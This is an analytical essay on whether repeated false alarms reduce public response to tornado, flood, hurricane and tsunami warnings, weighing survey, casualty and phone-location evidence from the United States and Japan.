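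A Japanese flood survey separates official and perceived false alarm ratios more carefully. In *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026) compared official ratios for individual municipalities with the perceptions of 997 residents of the flood-prone Kyushu region. Most residents considered a warning correct if the river reached a dangerous level or overflowed. The official ratio had no significant relationship with the perceived one, whatever definition people used, so differing definitions can't easily explain the mismatch. But people who perceived more false alarms were significantly less likely to evacuate.

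The results of the four surveys are hard to reconcile. A dash in the table marks a relationship outside a study's main findings:

| Survey | Official ratio and perceived ratio | Official ratio and response | Perceived ratio and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | No clear link | Higher ratio, less action | No clear link |
| Lim and colleagues | No link | No link | More perceived false alarms, slightly more action |
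| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy partly follows the local record | – | More perceived errors, less trust and less intended action |
| Watanabe and colleagues | No clear link | – | More perceived false alarms, less evacuation |

The Japanese result most resembles the fable, but the direction of causation is uncertain. Someone who stayed home during a flood warning may later justify the decision by recalling that such warnings are usually wrong. If perceptions do drive evacuation in Kyushu, more accurate warnings alone will not help much, because residents' beliefs don't follow the official record.

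### How an unknown ratio could change behavior

Trainor and colleagues' findings leave unclear how the official false alarm ratio could make residents less likely to shelter if those residents don't know how often their local warnings are false.

The surveys may have measured beliefs badly. Trainor and colleagues used a single rating, which they reduced to three levels, and most respondents gave it shortly after a real tornado, when they were probably not thinking mainly about false alarms. Such a crude measure could miss both the link between the official false-alarm ratio and people's beliefs and the link between those beliefs and their actions, even if false alarms affected behavior only by making people distrust warnings. Ripberger and colleagues' finding that perceptions partly follow the record gives this explanation some support.

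People could also learn from false alarms without counting them. Breznitz's volunteers were less frightened by the second threat of a shock without needing to calculate a false alarm ratio. A family that has sheltered in the bathroom during four false alarms may be slower to shelter after a fifth warning, yet still tell an interviewer that the warnings are good.

People's reported emotions fit this idea. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, people felt much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. Watanabe and colleagues found much the same in Japan. Someone who feels lucky that the tornado didn't come may not remember the warning as a mistake. In Kyushu, perceived false alarms also reduced evacuation less among people who felt positively about them. Watanabe and colleagues suggest encouraging the public to treat false alarms as evacuation drills.

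Alternatively, residents may follow people who do know the record. School principals, employers and television presenters have to respond to every warning, and they may become less insistent if many turn out false. Residents would then shelter less because fewer people were urging them to, even if they had no opinion about the warnings. None of the surveys tested this.

Alternatively, the official ratio may have no effect on behavior, and high-ratio counties may differ in other ways. This is the simplest explanation for Trainor and colleagues' result, because they compared only 17 counties and did not adjust for storm strength. It is harder to apply to Simmons and Sutter's casualty study, which covered the whole country for 19 years and did adjust for storm strength. Interviewing the same people before and after a false alarm would be a better test than comparing counties, and Trainor and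 colleagues recommend a study of this kind.

### Joplin and the move to fewer warnings

After one of the worst tornadoes of 2011 struck Joplin, Missouri, in May, the Weather Service interviewed residents about how they had responded. The Arkansas television station KATV (2012) posted passages from the Service's assessment. Many residents said that they "hear sirens all the time" and that sirens "go off for dark clouds". The Service concluded that a large number of them had become desensitized or complacent about sirens because they seemed to sound so often. Personal messages worked better for one woman, who was eating dinner in a restaurant with her family. A text message about the tornado and then a phone call persuaded them to take shelter there.

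The interviews are good evidence that some people in Joplin discounted the sirens. They don't show how many would have sheltered sooner if there had been fewer false alarms, because the Service had no similar town where sirens sounded less often to compare with Joplin. Survivors may also look for a reason why they were slow to act. And the residents were describing sirens, which can also sound during tests. About 7% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed defined a false alarm as a test or a malfunction, and the Service's false alarm ratio includes neither.

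Harold Brooks, a scientist at the government's severe storms laboratory, told The Christian Science Monitor that the Joplin findings were a key reason for the new attention to false alarms. Another was the outbreak of April 27, 2011, which killed 252 people in Alabama although some had as much as 40 minutes' warning. James Spann, a television meteorologist in Birmingham, said he had no doubt that the city's high false alarm ratio had killed people. But almost 80% of warnings there were false, only slightly above the national figure of 73%, and a violent tornado can kill people who shelter in an ordinary house.

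The shift to a higher threshold in 2012 followed, and Brooks said that forecasters' skill had not changed. The newspaper gives official figures for 2011 and 2015. The last three rows of the table apply them to 1,200 tornadoes, about the average number in a year, on the assumption that each true warning covers one tornado:

| | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 75% | 58% |
| False alarm ratio | 73% | 70% |
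| Official lead time | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Tornadoes with a warning | 900 | 696 |
| Tornadoes without a warning | 300 | 504 |
| False alarms | about 2,430 | about 1,620 |

(The newspaper mistakenly defines the hit rate as the share of warnings that come true, which in 2015 would have been 30%.)

The ratio barely improved because there were fewer true warnings as well as fewer false ones. But the number of false alarms fell by a third, or about four for every additional missed tornado. This should reduce the cry-wolf effect if residents respond to how often they shelter for nothing, but it would do little if they respond to the share of warnings that come true.

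The drop in lead time was smaller than it sounds for people who still got a warning. Brooks and Correia calculate that the average lead time for tornadoes with an advance warning was 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011 and 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016. The older official formula also includes tornadoes with no advance warning, counting each as zero minutes. If Brooks and Correia's figures are put into that formula, about two thirds of the fall between 2011 and 2015 comes from additional tornadoes with no advance warning. Simmons and Sutter had earlier found that deaths fell most with lead times of 10 to 15 minutes, so losing three minutes from 18.8 may have caused few additional deaths.

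An emergency manager in Minnesota told The Christian Science Monitor that the weak tornadoes behind most of the new misses usually hit cornfields and forests in his state. Strong tornadoes rarely strike without a warning. According to Cho and Kurdzo's figures for 1998 to 2017, about 95% of tornadoes in the third-highest of the six strength categories had a warning before or during the event, as did nearly all of those in the top two. These three categories included 970 tornadoes, or 3.5% of the total, and roughly 40 of them had no warning at all.

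### Whether casualties can show which threshold is better

We can learn almost nothing about the higher threshold by comparing deaths before 2012 with deaths in the few quiet years afterwards, because the number of deaths depends far more on where the strongest tornadoes go. Suppose tornadoes kill 70 people in an ordinary year, and the higher threshold reduces deaths by 4% to 11%, the benefit that Simmons and Sutter attributed to the earlier fall in false alarms. That would save three to eight people a year, whereas the Alabama outbreak killed 252 in a day. By early 2017, no season since the change had been as severe as that of 2011.

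Injuries would provide a better test than deaths because they are more common. Cho and Kurdzo note that researchers had shown that warnings reduce injuries, but that deaths are so rare that statistically significant results are hard to get. Researchers could also compare local offices that raised their warning threshold sharply with offices that changed it little, adjusting for the strength of each tornado and the housing in its path. Comparing each office with its own earlier results would remove lasting regional differences, such as the number of mobile homes.

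Even this comparison would measure two effects together. A higher threshold immediately leaves more tornadoes without a warning, while any gain in trust may take years to appear, so an early study could find only the harm from unwarned tornadoes. The calculation should also include the work and personal time that people lose by sheltering during false alarms, as Cho and Kurdzo do. A higher threshold reduces that loss whether or not it saves any lives.

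## Hurricane evacuations after storms that missed

Sheltering from a tornado at home can take less than an hour, while evacuating for a hurricane can take days and cost hundreds of dollars. An unnecessary evacuation therefore gives people a much better reason to ignore the next order than a false tornado warning does. If false alarms make anyone less likely to heed warnings, they should have that effect on coastal residents who evacuated for a storm that missed them.

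### Why the order comes before anyone knows the track

Evacuating a coast takes so long that officials have to order it while the storm could still miss. *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd* (Dow and Cutter, 2000) reports that about half a million people took part in the state's 1999 evacuation, and that driving 100 miles sometimes took over 15 hours.

Before Hurricane Fran in September 1996, the governor of South Carolina made evacuation mandatory between 3 and 4 p.m. on the day before landfall, about 29 hours ahead (Baker 1997, *Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in North and South Carolina*). Early forecasts had put landfall near Savannah, Georgia, but Fran came ashore at Cape Fear, North Carolina. Insured losses in North Carolina were over 60 times those in South Carolina.

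Suppose a hurricane will flood 60 miles of coast, and the forecast 36 hours ahead could be wrong by 100 miles in either direction. To protect everyone at risk, officials have to evacuate 260 miles, of which 200 (77%) will stay dry. Waiting would shrink the zone but leave people less time to get out. Lee County, Florida, reportedly issued its orders less than 36 hours before Hurricane Ian's landfall in 2022. Nearly half of Ian's deaths occurred there, and *Evacuation destination choices during Hurricane Ian* (2026) cites concerns that the delay contributed to them.

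Households that evacuate spend money on fuel and sometimes a hotel, lose wages and sit in traffic for hours, though more than half of the evacuees Baker interviewed stayed with friends or relatives. Hurricane Elena never struck most of the places it threatened in 1985. The National Research Council's *Hurricane Elena, Gulf Coast* (1991) recounts that people in many areas left, came home and were then told to leave again.

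These costs are usually worth paying. For example, a family of four might spend $1,000 to leave, while staying through a direct hit would give each of them a 1 in 500 chance of dying. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly the value American agencies use, staying through a hit costs $80,000 on average. By the cost-loss rule, the family should leave whenever the chance of a hit is above 1.25%, but it would then make dozens of wasted trips for each useful one, and few families would have the patience for that.

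### Bertha and Fran

In the summer of 1996, officials issued two almost identical evacuation orders for the South Carolina coast within two months, and both hurricanes hit North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, geographers at the University of South Carolina, used the two orders to look for a cry-wolf effect. Their 1998 paper became a standard reference on the question.

*Crying Wolf*, an online talk (Dow, 1998), describes a survey conducted less than two weeks after Hurricane Fran. Interviewers stood at the entrances of grocery and discount stores and questioned 271 South Carolina residents, 128 in Hilton Head in the south of the state and 143 in Myrtle Beach in the north. About 75% of the people approached across the whole survey agreed to take part. Of the South Carolinians, 42% had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in July and 60% for Fran, and 76% had made the same choice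 both times.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how many people gave up on evacuating. If 24% changed their behavior and the total who left rose by 18 points, about 21% must have stayed for Bertha and left for Fran, and only about 3% did the reverse. That 3% is about one in 14 of those who had left for Bertha. (The estimate assumes that everyone was in town for both storms, which the interviewers did not require.)

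Fran was the stronger storm, however, and its strength could have hidden a cry-wolf effect by drawing out people who would otherwise have stayed. Baker's telephone survey of 815 residents offers a better comparison because it covered both states. Bertha was a false alarm in South Carolina and a direct hit in southeastern North Carolina:

| | South Carolina | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Left for Bertha | 34% | 44% |
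| Left for Fran | 49% | 57% |
| Left for Fran, among those who had left for Bertha | 89% | 91% |
| Left for Fran, among those who had stayed for Bertha | 29% | 28% |

If a wasted trip discouraged people, those who left for Bertha in South Carolina should have been less willing to leave again than those who left in North Carolina, but the two groups differed by only two percentage points. This is the best evidence against a large cry-wolf effect in hurricane evacuations. However, the comparison included just 126 evacuees in one state and about 160 in the other, so the true gap could have been up to nine points. Baker's respondents were also recalling what they had done four to six months earlier.

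Few people cited past false alarms as a reason for staying. Most of Dow's respondents who stayed thought that the storm was unlikely to hit them hard or that their homes were safe. In Baker's survey, fewer than 10% of those who stayed for Fran mentioned having left unnecessarily in the past. When Dow's interviewers asked about the next hurricane, 48% said their decision would depend on factors such as the storm's strength and path, 21% said they would stay, and the rest said they would go. Only a few of those who planned to stay blamed false alarms, including one who said that "Government leaders cried wolf too often".

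Dow found that people had little regard for official advice. Between 15% and 18% named the Weather Channel, a cable station, as their most reliable source, compared with 6% to 8% for the governor's office. She interprets this as a loss of official credibility, but she had no measurement from before Hurricane Bertha, so residents may have preferred television all along.

An earlier review of evacuation studies (Baker, 1991) fits these results. According to Dow's summary, the review attributed differences in evacuation to how exposed the area was, what the authorities did, the type of housing, how much risk people already felt, and the threat from the particular storm. Dow does not list past false alarms among these factors.

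Dow and Cutter later followed 123 residents of Horry County, which includes Myrtle Beach, through six storms:

| Storm | Highest wind speed | Share who left |
|---|---|---|
| Bertha, July 1996 | 115 mph | 38% |
| Fran, September 1996 | 121 mph | 46% |
| Bonnie, August 1998 | 115 mph | 44% |
| Dennis, September 1999 | 104 mph | 17% |
| Floyd, September 1999 | 155 mph | 84% |
| Irene, October 1999 | 109 mph | 7% |

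Most of this group left for Floyd even though four storms had missed them in just over three years. But they had volunteered for follow-up interviews and then returned a mailed questionnaire, so they probably took hurricanes more seriously than their neighbors. In a random telephone survey, 62% of Horry County residents said they had left for Floyd. The low figure for Irene could reflect fatigue after Floyd's traffic jams, but Irene was also much weaker.

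### Irene and Sandy

New York is the best-known case on the other side. In August 2011, the city ordered about 370,000 people to leave low-lying areas before a different Hurricane Irene, which did less damage there than officials had feared. Fourteen months later, the city ordered an evacuation for Sandy. Many people stayed, including some who had left for Irene, and 43 people in the city died.

Newspapers reported that one Staten Island family evacuated for Irene and came home to find their house had been burgled. They stayed for Sandy, and the father and his 13-year-old daughter were killed. The burglary gave the family a more specific reason to stay than the cry-wolf effect, which people often use such stories to illustrate. They might have made the same choice even if Irene had flooded the next street.

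Individual cases also can't show how common the behavior was. Suppose half of the people under the Irene order left, and 11% of those evacuees stayed for Sandy, the same share as in South Carolina between Bertha and Fran. That would be about 20,000 people, enough for reporters to find many examples even though 89% of the evacuees left again. To blame Irene, researchers would need to compare the share of its evacuees who stayed for Sandy with the share among people who had evacuated for a storm that did hit them.

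### Surviving a storm unharmed

People can also become less willing to evacuate after a warning that was correct. If a family stays home during a hurricane that arrives as forecast and their house doesn't flood, they may conclude that the next hurricane won't hurt them either.

*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports two experiments on how people respond to near misses, where only luck prevented a disaster. In the first, people who learned of earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance, including those with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In the second, people decided whether to evacuate, and information about near misses still had a strong effect when the researchers varied the probability of hurricane damage.

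Varying the probability helps separate this from the cry-wolf effect. Someone can accept the forecaster's figure and still feel safer than it implies, because they credit their past luck to a sturdy house. A more accurate forecast would restore lost trust, but it wouldn't help someone who already believes the forecast and thinks the storm can't hurt them.

Some of this learning is reasonable outside the laboratory. Suppose a homeowner thinks their house is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 10% chance of damage in a hurricane, or weak, with a 50% chance. If the house comes through one hurricane undamaged, the homeowner should lower their estimate of the chance of damage in the next one from 30% to about 24%. A storm that turned away should not change the estimate, because it provides no evidence of how sturdy the house is.

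Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and less if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Officials might therefore encourage more caution by showing residents what the storm nearly damaged, such as a bedroom just missed by a falling tree, than by congratulating them on their escape.

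These experiments used written scenarios, so nobody had to leave a real home. The surveys from the Carolinas are at least compatible with their results. In Dow's survey, the largest group of determined stayers thought their homes were safe, and in Baker's, people who had lived on the coast longer were less likely to leave for Fran. But long-term residents may simply be people who were never much afraid of hurricanes.

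### What people say and what their phones show

People's stated plans do not reliably predict whether they will evacuate. In 1997, Ruch and Schumann predicted that 89% of residents in a Texas coastal area would evacuate; when Hurricane Bret struck in 1999, 29% did. Other comparisons are closer. *Attitudes hamper hurricane evacuations* (2012), a news article on a University of South Carolina survey, reports that 61% of the state's coastal residents would not leave for a Category 1 or 2 hurricane. The other 39% might leave, a share close to the 34% to 42% who had left for Bertha. Of 47 people in the Horry County group who said in 1998 that their next decision would depend on a storm's severity, 85% left for Floyd. Conditional plans like these may predict behavior better than a simple yes or no.

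Phone-location data can be used to measure evacuation without relying on surveys. Companies collect positions from apps, and researchers infer that a phone's owner lives where the phone usually is at night. Cambridge Systematics' *Florida Statewide Regional Evacuation Study Program* (2021) counted a phone as evacuated if it was away from home for most of a day around the time of the storm and met other conditions. By this measure, 15.7% of residents in the areas studied left for Matthew in 2016, 29.3% for Irma in 2017 and 23.8% for Michael in 2018. In the zones most exposed to flooding, the figures were 38%, 54% and 55%.

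Even in a period with no hurricane, the phone-based method classed up to about 10% of people as evacuees. This may partly explain a large discrepancy in three counties of the Florida Panhandle, far from Irma's landfall, where phone data showed that 21% to 23% of people had left and a survey found only 3% to 5%. Cambridge Systematics attributes such gaps to small samples, but the survey had 196 respondents in those counties, too many for chance to be a good explanation. Agreement between the two sources elsewhere is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the analysts had adjusted the method to match the survey.

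Matthew and Irma also allow a rough test for a cry-wolf effect, because Matthew stayed off the Florida coast and Irma threatened the state 11 months later. In the eleven counties where the study gives figures for both storms, the phone data show higher evacuation for Irma in seven and lower in four, while the survey shows lower evacuation in seven, higher in two and no change in two. Both show a clear fall in Nassau and St. Johns counties, where evacuation for Matthew had been highest, but these counties are in the northeast of the state and Irma came ashore in the southwest. The phone method also used a looser rule for Irma, which raised its count. The two measures disagree too much about whether evacuation rose or fell to be used to detect a modest loss of trust.

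Later research has mostly addressed other questions. Anyidoho, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Can visits to certain businesses help predict evacuation decisions in real time?*, used phone data from three hurricanes to test whether shopping trips reveal who is about to leave. *Evacuation destination choices during Hurricane Ian* uses records from over nine million devices, but they cover only about three weeks in 2022, so they can't show whether a phone's owner had evacuated in an earlier year for a storm that missed. Survey researchers have also neglected the question. *Evacuation from Natural Disasters*, a systematic review, found that researchers examined prior experience less often than other influences and seldom followed people over time.

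Evacuation rates from single storms are therefore easy to misread. As Dorian approached, Claims Journal's *Southeast Officials Worry About Storm Evacuation Fatigue* (2019) reported concern that residents were tiring of repeated orders. The public broadcaster SCETV then reported an official estimate that 15% to 40% had left the evacuation zones around Myrtle Beach, well below the 62% for Floyd in the same county. The gap isn't clear evidence of fatigue, because Dorian had weakened by the time it reached the Carolinas, and the Dorian figure was an emergency manager's estimate while the Floyd figure came from a telephone survey. Five years later, after several more hurricanes, 80% to 90% of people left some of the most threatened parts of Florida before Milton, according to Harvard Gazette's *Amid Hurricane Milton's devastation, a sliver of good news* (2024). Helene had flooded much of the same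 coast two weeks earlier, so the high figure is weak evidence of how people respond after a miss.

### The people who never leave

Dow worried that false alarms could create a growing group of people who refuse to evacuate, even if average evacuation rates stayed steady. She described an "evacuation-resistant" population of almost a third of residents, although she also reported that 21% said they would stay next time.

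Wasted trips probably don't explain why most of this group said they would not leave for another hurricane, since 81% of them had stayed for both Bertha and Fran. They may have left for an earlier storm or seen neighbors return from an unnecessary evacuation, but they had not evacuated themselves in 1996. Most people who had made a wasted trip evacuated again. Between 7% and 11% did not, depending on the survey, but the false alarm can't explain all of these cases, because 9% of Bertha's evacuees in North Carolina also stayed for Fran.

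Orders appear to matter more than a history of misses. Gellman (2024) estimates that people will bear nearly twice the cost to evacuate under a mandatory order as under a voluntary one, and finds that voluntary orders make no difference. In the South Carolina neighborhoods nearest the sea, 81% of those who understood that they had to leave for Fran did so, compared with 44% of the quarter of residents who heard no official call to leave. If everyone had understood the order and responded in the same way, the evacuation rate would have risen from 66% to 81%. That estimate is optimistic, because people who had already decided to go may be more likely to remember being told. But even if Bertha deterred all of the 11% who left for it and then stayed for Fran, it lowered the evacuation rate in those neighborhoods by only about six points.

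## Tsunami warnings followed by small waves

Officials often have to order coastal evacuations before anyone knows how large a tsunami will be, just as they order hurricane evacuations before they know the storm's track. A wave usually arrives, but if it is only a foot high, people who spent the night on high ground have to decide for themselves whether the warning was false.

### How forecasters estimate a wave

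Most tsunamis start when an earthquake suddenly lifts or drops the sea floor, displacing a large mass of water. Seismometers detect the shaking within minutes, so the first warning is based on the earthquake's position and magnitude, which predict the size of the wave poorly. Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, writes that the wave also depends on how deep the earthquake was and how much of its energy went into the water above. Forecasts improve once the wave passes deep-ocean buoys and tide gauges on islands along its route. Businger says forecasts that use those measurements come within 10% to 20% of the observed heights.

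Forecasters can do more of this before the wave reaches land when the earthquake is farther away. *Personal Accounts from Survivors of the Hilo Tsunamis of 1946 and 1960* (Johnston, 2003) gives the longest possible warning time in Hawaii as 15 hours for a tsunami from South America and 5 to 10 minutes for a local one.

Early forecasts tend to be too high because officials plan for the worst wave that the earthquake could plausibly have caused. A table from Japan's Cabinet Office includes the forecast and measured heights for these seven warnings:

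| Earthquake | Forecast height | Highest wave measured |
|---|---|---|
| Near Ishigaki, March 2002 | 2 m | 0.06 m |
| Near Taiwan, March 2002 | 1 m | 0.12 m |
| Off Tokachi, September 2003 | 2 m | 2.55 m |
| Off Mie, September 2004 | 1 m | 0.93 m |
| Kuril Islands, November 2006 | 2 m | 0.84 m |
| Kuril Islands, January 2007 | 1 m | 0.43 m |
| Near Okinawa, February 2010 | 1 m | 0.13 m |

Only the 2003 wave was higher than forecast, and the median wave was about 40% of its forecast height. If the forecasts had been best guesses, about half of the waves should have been higher than forecast.

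A tsunami followed each of the other six warnings, so they were false alarms only if the term includes warnings followed by waves smaller than expected. In 2010, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued a tsunami warning when it expected a wave of at least 1 meter, and a less serious advisory for 0.2 to 1 meter, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. All six waves were below the warning threshold, and three were too small even for an advisory.

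Officials can be right to warn even when the wave turns out to be small, since a modest chance of a deadly one can justify an evacuation. Gauges may also miss the highest waves. Kenji Satake, an earthquake researcher quoted in PreventionWeb's *Japan*, says waves in the innermost part of a gulf can be twice as high as at the observation point. He advises people to treat the forecasts as worst cases.

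### Hilo in 1960

In April 1946, a tsunami from Alaska struck Hilo, a town on the island of Hawaii, without any warning and killed 96 people. By 1960 the town had sirens, but a tsunami from Chile killed 61 people there early on May 23 that year, about 13 hours after the police received the first notice.

Residents had just had something close to a false alarm. On May 21, after a large earthquake in Chile, scientists in Honolulu issued a tsunami watch. Only a small wave reached Hilo Bay, and they canceled the alert that evening. A far larger earthquake followed the next day. Johnston reconstructs what happened from the logs of local agencies and the accounts of scientists:

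| Time, May 22–23 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:58 a.m. | A volcano observatory scientist tells Hilo police to expect a tsunami around midnight |
| 6:47 p.m. | Scientists in Honolulu issue an official warning, with no reports yet from between Chile and Hawaii |
| 8:35 p.m. | Hilo's sirens begin to sound |
| About 9 p.m. | Radio stations report waves three feet high in Tahiti |
| 12:13 a.m. | The first wave crests at 4 feet |
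| 12:46 a.m. | The second wave crests at 9 feet |
| 1:04 a.m. | A nearly vertical wall of water 20 feet high reaches the town |

Soon afterwards, the psychologist Roy Lachman and two colleagues surveyed 327 adults from the affected areas. About 95% had heard the siren, but only 130 people (40%) left before the tsunami struck. Of the 294 people who described their response to the siren, 131 waited for more information, 94 left, 44 carried on as normal, and 25 did something else.

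These answers suggest confusion more than distrust. The authorities had changed the siren code a few months earlier. Under the old code, the first siren announced a warning, the second meant "evacuate", and the third sounded just before the waves arrived. Under the new code, a single siren meant "evacuate immediately", but many people stayed at home waiting for the second. Lachman says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Lost in Translation* that the telephone book, the official source on the sirens, called the signal only an "alert" and gave no instructions.

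Some people heard that the water had risen three feet in Tahiti, concluded that they were safe and went to bed. Reefs and steep offshore slopes protect Tahiti, so a seismologist would have taken the same report as a sign of a huge wave in Hawaii. After midnight, a Honolulu radio station announced that no wave had arrived yet, although the first had already reached Hilo. Johnston writes that many people went home after hearing the reports and were caught by the third wave.

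Some residents discounted the warning because of earlier false alarms. One survivor recalled that her husband had dismissed it as "just another false alarm". Another had fetched her parents from their store each time the sirens sounded that week. On the last night her father insisted on going back at about 11 p.m. because he thought this was a false alarm too. Johnston concludes that small tsunamis had made the town complacent.

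These survivors gave their accounts decades later, when they knew the outcome, and the accounts can't show how common the attitude was. The 44 people who carried on as normal, 15% of those who described their response, are the most likely to have distrusted the siren. Some of the 131 who waited may also have done so because no destructive wave had followed the previous day's alert. Johnston and colleagues (2012), in *An examination of hazard communication logs and public response*, attribute the loss of life partly to poor communication between agencies, inaccurate media reports and limited public knowledge of tsunamis.

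Experience of a real disaster misled people too. According to the US Geological Survey, people stayed in the Waiakea area in 1960 because the 1946 tsunami had done little damage there. Waiakea was among the worst-hit areas in 1960.

Sirens remained a poor way to tell people what to do. *Tsunami Warnings*, a later survey in Hawaii, found that only 13% of respondents understood what the siren meant. Long-term residents did not consistently understand it better than newcomers.

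### The 1986 evacuation and the case for buoys

On May 7, 1986, Hawaii evacuated its coasts after an earthquake of about magnitude 8 off Alaska's Aleutian Islands. The largest wave was about two feet high and did no damage. According to a report from the time in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, more than 8,000 people were in evacuation centers on Oahu and drivers were stuck for hours. A scientist at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center insisted that the warning had not been a false alarm, because the waves were real and Hawaii had come close to a destructive one.

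The evacuation cost the state 63 million Australian dollars, according to ScienceAlert. Slides on the website OceanExpert say the state government had sent everyone home, which caused a massive traffic jam on the coast just as the tsunami arrived. A large wave could have been disastrous. Under the new instructions, people were to stay put unless they were in a hazard zone, in which case they were to walk to safety. The slides also say that three of four evacuations in Hawaii had been for tsunamis that destroyed nothing. They recommend replacing "false alarm" with "non-destructive tsunami", which is accurate but probably means little to people who spent an evening in evacuation traffic.

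The 1986 evacuation shows why it is useful to measure waves at sea. The following year, the United States began the DART program, which placed buoys across the Pacific to detect changes in water pressure as a tsunami passes. Scientists can then check whether there is a tsunami and how large it is before it reaches distant coasts. Unlike a higher warning threshold, these measurements can reduce false alarms without causing more misses. NOAA, the US agency that developed the buoys, credits accurate forecasts with avoiding false alarms in 2009 and prompting appropriate evacuations in 2011.

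ScienceAlert says that fewer false alarms have improved public confidence, but gives no figures. The buoys may be worth their cost even without a cry-wolf effect, because each unnecessary evacuation is expensive.

### Japan in 2010 and 2011

On February 28, 2010, after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile, the Japan Meteorological Agency forecast waves of 3 meters or more for parts of northeastern Japan. The waves measured there were 0.9 to 1.2 meters high. NILIM, a Japanese government research institute, records that some warnings stayed in force for over 17 hours. SGGP's *Japan apologises for major tsunami alert* (2010) reports that an agency official apologized for the long alerts and for forecasts that were "a bit too big".

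Experts disagreed about whether the warnings around the Pacific had been excessive. *Model response to Chile quake?* (Schiermeier, 2010) reports that researchers had judged within a little over two hours that damage outside Chile was unlikely. However, *Signs of tsunami complacency* (The Japan Times, 2010) says the waves did great damage to fish and shellfish farms in northeastern Japan.

In 2010, local authorities ordered or advised about 1.7 million people to leave, and NILIM cites a report that only 3.8% did so. In Scientific American's *Japan Faces Up to Failure of Its Earthquake Preparations*, the disaster researcher Yoshiaki Kawata gives nearly the same figures as a sign that people had become relaxed about tsunamis. But the small waves that year can't explain the low evacuation rate, because people decided whether to leave before they saw them. Repeated small waves in earlier years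 and faith in sea walls may have contributed.

Memories of a real disaster could instead make people more likely to heed a warning. After striking Hilo, the 1960 Chilean tsunami killed 41 people in the Japanese town of Minami Sanriku. A 79-year-old survivor told AFP (2010) that she had been thinking about the disaster's anniversary just before the new warning, and she headed for high ground.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off northeastern Japan caused a tsunami that killed nearly 20,000 people. Some residents may have left too late if they had learned from the 2010 tsunami to discount warnings. *Decision-Making of Evacuation from Tohoku Tsunami in 2011* (Kanai and Katada, 2012) compared how people responded to the two tsunamis, because both had brought warnings for the whole Pacific coast. But the ground shook violently before the 2011 tsunami, whereas the 2010 earthquake was on the other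 side of the ocean. Kanai and Katada therefore included both the strength of the shaking and the forecast tsunami height in their model of how people decide to evacuate.

The shaking could easily hide any loss of trust. A better test would compare people who felt the same shaking in 2011 but had different experiences in 2010, such as those who had evacuated for nothing and neighbors who had stayed. People who evacuate once are probably more cautious in general, so researchers would still have to account for that difference.

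Discover reports that after the 2010 tsunami, about 70% of Japanese respondents in surveys by Oki and other scientists recognized that a 10-foot wave was a hazard. When the scientists asked again after the March 2011 disaster, people thought a wave had to be higher to be dangerous. Ten feet may have sounded mild compared with the enormous waves they had just seen or heard about. A disaster can therefore weaken people's response to later warnings without making them distrust the warnings.

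Unlike the 2010 warning, the first warning in 2011 forecast waves that were too small. Three minutes after the earthquake, the agency estimated its magnitude at 7.9 and forecast waves of 3 meters in Iwate and Fukushima and 6 meters in Miyagi, according to Risk Frontiers. The earthquake was actually magnitude 9.0, with about 45 times as much energy, and the waves were over 10 meters high. Cyranoski, in *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates*, quotes an agency official admitting that the forecast "led to a slow evacuation". Anyone who stayed because a sea wall looked high enough to stop a 3-meter wave believed the warning, so this delay was not a cry-wolf effect.

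The two errors could still have combined, though this is a guess. A resident of Iwate who heard a forecast of 3 meters in 2010 and then saw waves of about 1 meter might have expected 1 meter again when the agency forecast 3 meters in 2011.

The agency has since stopped giving heights in meters in its first warnings for very large earthquakes. A forecast made three minutes after an earthquake is very uncertain, and people can't see that from a single height as they could from a probability.

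### After the Kamchatka earthquake of 2025

On July 30, 2025 (July 29 in Hawaii), a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula led to tsunami warnings around the Pacific. Many people on Japan's coast felt no strong shaking, so the warnings were almost their only sign of danger.

*Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking* (Hasegawa and Takabatake, 2026) surveyed 283 residents of Shingu, a coastal city about 2,800 km from the earthquake. Officials issued an advisory at 8:37 a.m., a warning at 9:40 and an evacuation order at 10:51. The wave was about half a meter high. Only 18% of respondents evacuated. The share was 31% among those who believed they were inside the flood zone and 11% among those who believed they were outside it. Official announcements prompted 81% of the evacuees to leave.

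The most common reasons for staying were that people thought they were safe (54%) and that they had to work (24%). Many of those who felt safe were probably right, because the flood zone came from a map of the worst tsunami expected from a nearby earthquake, about 14 meters high. People near the zone's edge would have been safe from a 3-meter wave, the highest that an ordinary tsunami warning implies. The survey was small and online, and it underrepresented older people.

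Ohtomo and Kimura, in *Behavioral decision-making processes in tsunami evacuation following the Kamchatka Peninsula earthquake*, questioned 1,155 people who had been within 4 km of the coast in areas under a warning:

| | During the advisory | During the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuated | 23% | 17% |
| Deliberately stayed where they were | 31% | 41% |
| Took no action | 46% | 41% |

People in all three groups often said they had thought it safer to stay where they were. Those who took no action also commonly thought it "would probably be fine this time". This answer is the closest to a cry-wolf effect, since respondents may have remembered earlier warnings that came to nothing, but they may instead have reasoned that the earthquake was far away. Ohtomo and Kimura interpret the answer as optimism.

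In *Resident Evacuation and Municipal Response Following the Issuance of a Tsunami Warning*, Kawamura, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) mapped where residents of Kushiro, on the northern island of Hokkaido, went after a warning. Some traveled far beyond the areas at risk, and the city needed more evacuation centers than it had planned for. The study doesn't show what share of residents left, but this response would be unexpected if residents had stopped heeding warnings.

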